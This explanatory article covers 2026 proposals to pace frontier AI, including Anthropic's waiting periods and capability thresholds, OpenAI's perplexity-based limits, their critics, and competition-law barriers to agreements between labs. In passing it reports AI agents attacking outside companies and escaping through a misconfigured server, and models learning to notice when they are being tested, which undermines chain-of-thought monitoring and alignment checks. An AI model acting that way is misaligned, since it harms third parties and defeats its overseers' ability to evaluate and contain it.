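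A lab could send a smaller warning and keep the option to continue. It might stop all frontier training for 30 days, let evaluators confirm this, and promise to extend the halt by 30 days each time its main rivals joined or stayed in. This offer would be more convincing than a conditional pledge because the lab would give up training time before anyone else did. If labs are usually a few months apart, it would also be unlikely to fall far behind. Anthropic's six-week delay in November could have worked like this, but Amodei tied any extension to the company's own progress on safety and security, so rivals could not extend it by stopping too.

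## Agreed limits on the pace of development, and competition law

Labs that won't agree to stop development may still agree to slow it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Labs that agree on a pace keep training models, but they might wait before using a new model in their research, or hold it back until they can monitor it well enough. In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his November essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

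A strict enough limit turns into a halt. If labs agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can monitor their models, and nobody works out how, they all stop at that level.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time to work on alignment. The proposals below can be judged against that length of time, and a limit that delays development by only a few weeks falls far short of it.

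### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition by lab employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but doesn't ask any lab to slow down. It says that the world may need "the option to buy time", and that it currently has no way to do so across the whole frontier.

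Many of the people who run the labs also signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They have enough authority to start building some of the tools themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote next to his signature that he would like labs to begin designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

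### Amodei's plan for democracies and for China

After embedded evaluators, the next step in Amodei's September plan is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how this might work. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed alignment checks before its lab developed or deployed it further. This is an if-then commitment that the labs make together. The labs could also limit what goes into a model, such as the computing power for training, the kind of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

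Amodei wants governments to regulate all the American frontier labs, including those that won't cooperate. But laws take time, so he thinks labs should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law.

The last step is coordination with China and other authoritarian states. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles.

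The columnist Aditya Sinha points out that satellites can count missiles but can't tell whether a data centre is being used by an AI to train its successor or to answer users' questions. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. If the same logic holds for AI, the United States and China could first agree to limit things they can observe, such as the number of chips in a data centre. A limit on self-improvement would require inspections inside Chinese and American labs.

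Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and through stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. That could make an agreement harder to reach, because he would be asking China to accept limits while the United States tries to hold it back. Sinha cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. If the model is right, showing Chinese labs the evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face attack might do more to bring about a slowdown than further export controls, though those may be worth having for other reasons.

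### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned part of this plan into an outline for federal legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises the essay:

- **Risk assessment.** A lab assesses the risks of a frontier model whenever it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It also discloses serious incidents.
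- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. Regulators can block a release, and they can also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab has to let them in.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
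- **Pacing the frontier.** A lab can't train or deploy a model beyond set levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block internal training goes well beyond current state laws and the White House accord. It would cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft bill if Nathan Calvin is right about how much state law it would override. A final bill would show which of these Anthropic is willing to fight for.

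#### What the speed limit would restrict

Labs have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly in mundane ways such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei wants to rule out the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor and that successor builds the next one without anyone understanding or intervening. He suggests separating the two with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could increase substantially.

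During the wait, the lab can still do research with its older model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does. A 90-day wait then delays the next model by 45 days. These are the delays in some other cases, provided the lab doesn't finish the next model during the wait:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
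| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore holds a lab back very little while AI adds little to its research, and more once AI starts to speed that research up dramatically. This seems like a good property for a limit on the pace of development.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much time Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait could gain. If six more generations of Claude remain before people can no longer stop it, and research halts completely during each wait, the total is 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei says he needs. Both figures would be lower if research continued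 with older models during the waits.

A lab could also get around the rule by using a partly trained version of a model before the waiting period starts, or by advancing in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. Safety research would presumably be exempt, as it is under Anthropic's own wait, but some safety techniques also make models more capable. The rule could still be useful, but an agency would need people inside the lab to enforce it.

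### What Anthropic is doing voluntarily

Anthropic has taken several steps of its own, which Amodei describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Parekh give most of the details:

- For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately.
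- It has pushed back pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make models more capable. More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders.
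- It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments.
- It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own.
- It is improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and checks whether major new methods are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

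The pause on releases is the easiest step for outsiders to check, because customers would notice if Anthropic ended it. But the company can still use unreleased models internally. Only someone inside can tell whether the 14-day wait or the training delay is real, so verifying them would be a useful task for METR's embedded team. The 18,000 fixes are hard to assess without knowing how serious the flaws were.

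Moving so many people seems the most meaningful step, because they would otherwise have been improving Anthropic's models. The 14-day wait may barely slow Anthropic down if it would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway.

Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading afterward. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against the argument that a listed company can't afford to slow down.

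### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would limit how capable models become rather than how soon a lab can use them. Labs wouldn't go past an agreed log-perplexity until they could monitor their models better, and further limits would follow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, he wants a standard that sets a first limit and specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it".

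Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, Free Press Journal reports. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and look for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become better at noticing when they are being tested. He also thinks AI could discover a burst of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it could help with monitoring. If that's right, labs would need to agree on a limit before the burst starts.

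Suppose the labs set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.72, a number invented for illustration. The score falls gradually during pretraining, so a lab could monitor it and stop the run at 0.73. Most dangerous capabilities are harder to limit this way, because a lab usually discovers them only after building the model. But a lab could stay at 0.73 and still make the finished model far more capable through better post-training, so Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, though he hasn't said which.

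Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They want passing the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor the models.

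They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Few people at any lab would disagree. But nobody could show that a lab had broken this promise until it was too late, so a lab would give up very little by signing it.

### What an agreed limit needs

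To make a limit work, labs or governments need a measure that they can compare across labs, a trigger, a condition for going on, someone to check, and a response to cheating. The main proposals provide some of these:

| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability thresholds | OpenAI's common limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | "Significantly greater capabilities", still to be defined | Still open, though Amodei welcomes perplexity | Perplexity and other evaluations |
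| Trigger | A lab trains such a model | A model reaches a set level | The score reaches a level nobody has named |
| Condition for going on | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides | Safety and security improve to match | Labs reach a monitoring milestone |
| Check | Embedded evaluators | Government or licensed testers | Nobody named |
| Response to cheating | Whatever penalties the law sets | Regulators block training or release | None named |

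The employees' petition doesn't supply any of these, since its point is that somebody should develop them.

OpenAI's column has serious gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without verification, a careful lab would wait at the limit while worrying that a rival had secretly passed it. OpenAI itself complains in its essay that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

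The two companies' proposals could fit together fairly well. Perplexity could be one of the measures for Amodei's thresholds, and his licensed testers could run every lab's model on the same secret text. The proposals differ mainly on who decides. OpenAI relies on labs agreeing among themselves, while Amodei wants a law. A law looks better for checking compliance and punishing violations, though labs could probably settle the technical details faster than Congress.

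#### A standards body

An industry standards body could do some of this work without waiting for Congress. It could keep the measure up to date, run the tests and publish what a lab has to show before continuing. People have been discussing such a body since Demis Hassabis published an essay in July 2026.

It is unclear whether the proposed self-regulator will be created. Sinha writes, without giving a source, that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) blocked it in August by telephoning President Trump and arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. All three companies signed the White House accord the following month, and Altman says labs agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he thinks a discussion of perplexity could further that goal.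 Labs may therefore set standards together even if they never create the self-regulator.

The worry about entrenchment is reasonable, though its strength depends heavily on who votes. If the three leading labs wrote the tests, they could choose ones that suit their own models. Independent members, published criteria and a right of appeal for smaller labs would reduce this risk.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

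Häggström thinks pacing is nowhere near enough. He compares the labs to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, not knowing where the edge is. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would be a more accurate figure for the proposal, and that the driver should stop. He also thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

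His metaphor leaves out what the driver could learn along the way. Amodei argues that researchers are learning a lot from current models, so going more slowly gives them time to find out where the edge is. Even a modest slowdown helps if they are learning quickly, but otherwise only stopping does. Either way, 84 days probably wouldn't make much difference, so Häggström's criticism of the voluntary wait seems right even if pacing in general is worthwhile.

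In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation but doubts it would be effective. He thinks a lab could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much of his opposition rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for that belief, or for why Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

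#### Protecting the leaders

Other critics think pacing serves Anthropic's own interests. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that Amodei is following a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to laws that banned selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more. In its view, Amodei both makes the moral case for restrictions and stands to gain from them.

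The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could bear the cost of heavy regulation. It also objects to METR's ties to Anthropic. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. These ties are a good reason for governments to license several evaluators, though they don't show that METR has been lenient, and METR has publicly rejected some of Anthropic's arguments.

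Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the cartel theory well. A company looking for protection would usually want federal law to replace stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits, and he opposes both. New companies wouldn't have to follow the rules until they got close to the frontier. A limit on capability also disadvantages the leader most, because if the leader has to wait at a threshold for six months, a rival that was six months behind can catch up.

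All the labs near the frontier could profit from an agreed delay. Each would save the cost of training its next model while customers kept paying for the current one. A challenger that needed a much better model to win customers would lose its chance. Good motives wouldn't change these effects, so the way to guard against them is to have somebody other than the leading labs set the limits.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

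Within three days of the September essay, according to The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that the two leading labs don't need anyone's permission to slow down and that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages them from building misaligned models.

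Sacks is right that each lab can slow down by itself, but this doesn't help a lab that is afraid of being overtaken. Sinha answers the point about lawsuits. OpenAI's agents attacked companies that weren't its customers. A court can only award damages after the harm is done, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody who could pay.

The administration has nonetheless taken some steps towards oversight. It negotiated the White House accord and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November, but neither limits how fast labs can develop AI.

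The hotline and Global Times' hostile response to the September plan suggest that Beijing is more open to sharing information about accidents than to accepting a limit on the pace of development. Sharing accident information is probably the easier place for the two governments to start.

### Why competition law gets in the way

American labs face an antitrust problem even before the question of coordinating with China arises. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver just to let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

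Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. These include agreements to fix prices or restrict output, because such agreements almost always hurt customers.

A pacing agreement can look much like a restriction on output. Suppose two labs would each spend $10 billion on a better model this year, mainly because the other is doing so. If they agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion and their customers are left with the old models. The agreement would look the same to a court whether the labs were worried about catastrophe or just wanted to save the money.

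Felstead, who works on AI policy at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that the legal risk depends on whether there is an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, even if it did so under public pressure. Two labs can also publish similar proposals on the same day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 30 November, because similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. The risk grows when labs make promises to each other. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more effective, but they also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms.

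Conditional pledges are awkward under competition law. A lab that says "we will stop if you stop" could argue that it is only announcing its own policy, but if every rival accepts in similar words, a plaintiff could call that an offer and an acceptance.

#### Does safety count as a defence?

The main precedent, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is discouraging. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs that defended an agreement to slow down on safety grounds would be making almost the same argument.

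Holland & Knight also cites *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They said higher fees would give defendants a better defence. The Supreme Court still found their boycott illegal per se.

Felstead thinks a case about AI could turn out differently. The possible harm is catastrophic, and it would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from a lab. The engineers' association was worried about clients getting poor work, which is closer to an ordinary market concern. A court might therefore be more willing to accept a pause that outsiders monitor and that begins when a model fails a dangerous-capability test.

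Labs that agree to limit the pace of development could face years of litigation from customers, who can claim triple damages, and from state attorneys general before they learn whether the agreement is lawful. They may therefore avoid even lawful cooperation.

### Ways to make an agreement lawful

Felstead, writing in Lawfare, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reissue their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into such guidance, and several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. In the new guidance, the agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of an agreed pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

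Federal guidance would help, but it doesn't bind courts, and a state attorney general or a customer could still sue. The waiver Amodei wants would have the same limits if it amounts to a promise by federal agencies not to prosecute. A waiver that labs could rely on would probably have to come from Congress.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and if the partners notify the government, they are liable for single rather than triple damages. But it generally doesn't protect promises to restrict the partners' other research. Labs could use it to build better monitoring tools together, but not to agree on how fast each develops models.

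Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require labs to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other, so the competition-law problem would mostly disappear. He also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term. Labs can still lobby for such a law together, because competition law generally allows rivals to do so.

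He warns against giving AI labs a general exemption from competition law. The industry is already concentrated, and he wants any protection for safety agreements to be narrow enough that labs can't use it to hide ordinary collusion. This seems right, since a permission to share failed safety tests doesn't need to cover prices, customers or release dates.

### Sharing incidents, adopting a test, halting training

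The legal risk to labs depends on what they agree to do. Sharing incident data is probably the safest option. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that its agents escaped through a badly configured server, neither company has promised to produce less, and both can fix their servers. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason and find clear benefits. The labs would risk breaking competition law if they used the same channel to tell each other when their next models will be ready, because they could use that information to coordinate releases.

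Adopting a common test is also fairly safe under competition law, as long as each lab decides for itself what to do with the results. For example, all the frontier labs could agree to measure log-perplexity on the same text and publish their scores. But a test can also be used to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep a rival's plastic product out of the association's code. One of the steel companies appealed, and the Supreme Court refused to give it immunity from a competition lawsuit. A lab that made open-weight models could bring a similar complaint if its closed rivals designed a test that open models couldn't pass. Such a complaint would be much harder to win if the test were designed through an open process with outside experts.

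An agreement between labs to halt training carries the most legal risk. The labs would be promising each other to limit what they supply, and a court might condemn the contract without considering safety. Using a shared auditor, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, is easier to defend because each lab signs only with the auditor. Felstead still sees a problem, because one lab's failed test would force its competitors to stop too. For now, a lab can lawfully halt if it makes the decision alone, and all the labs could lawfully halt together if legislation required it.

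Pachocki's proposal combines a common test with a possible halt. Labs can probably adopt his measure and publish their scores today. If they also promise each other not to go below 0.72, they are agreeing to restrict development, and their lawyers may well tell them to wait for Congress to act. In the meantime, each lab could announce its own limit, give its own reasons, and ask for nothing in return.
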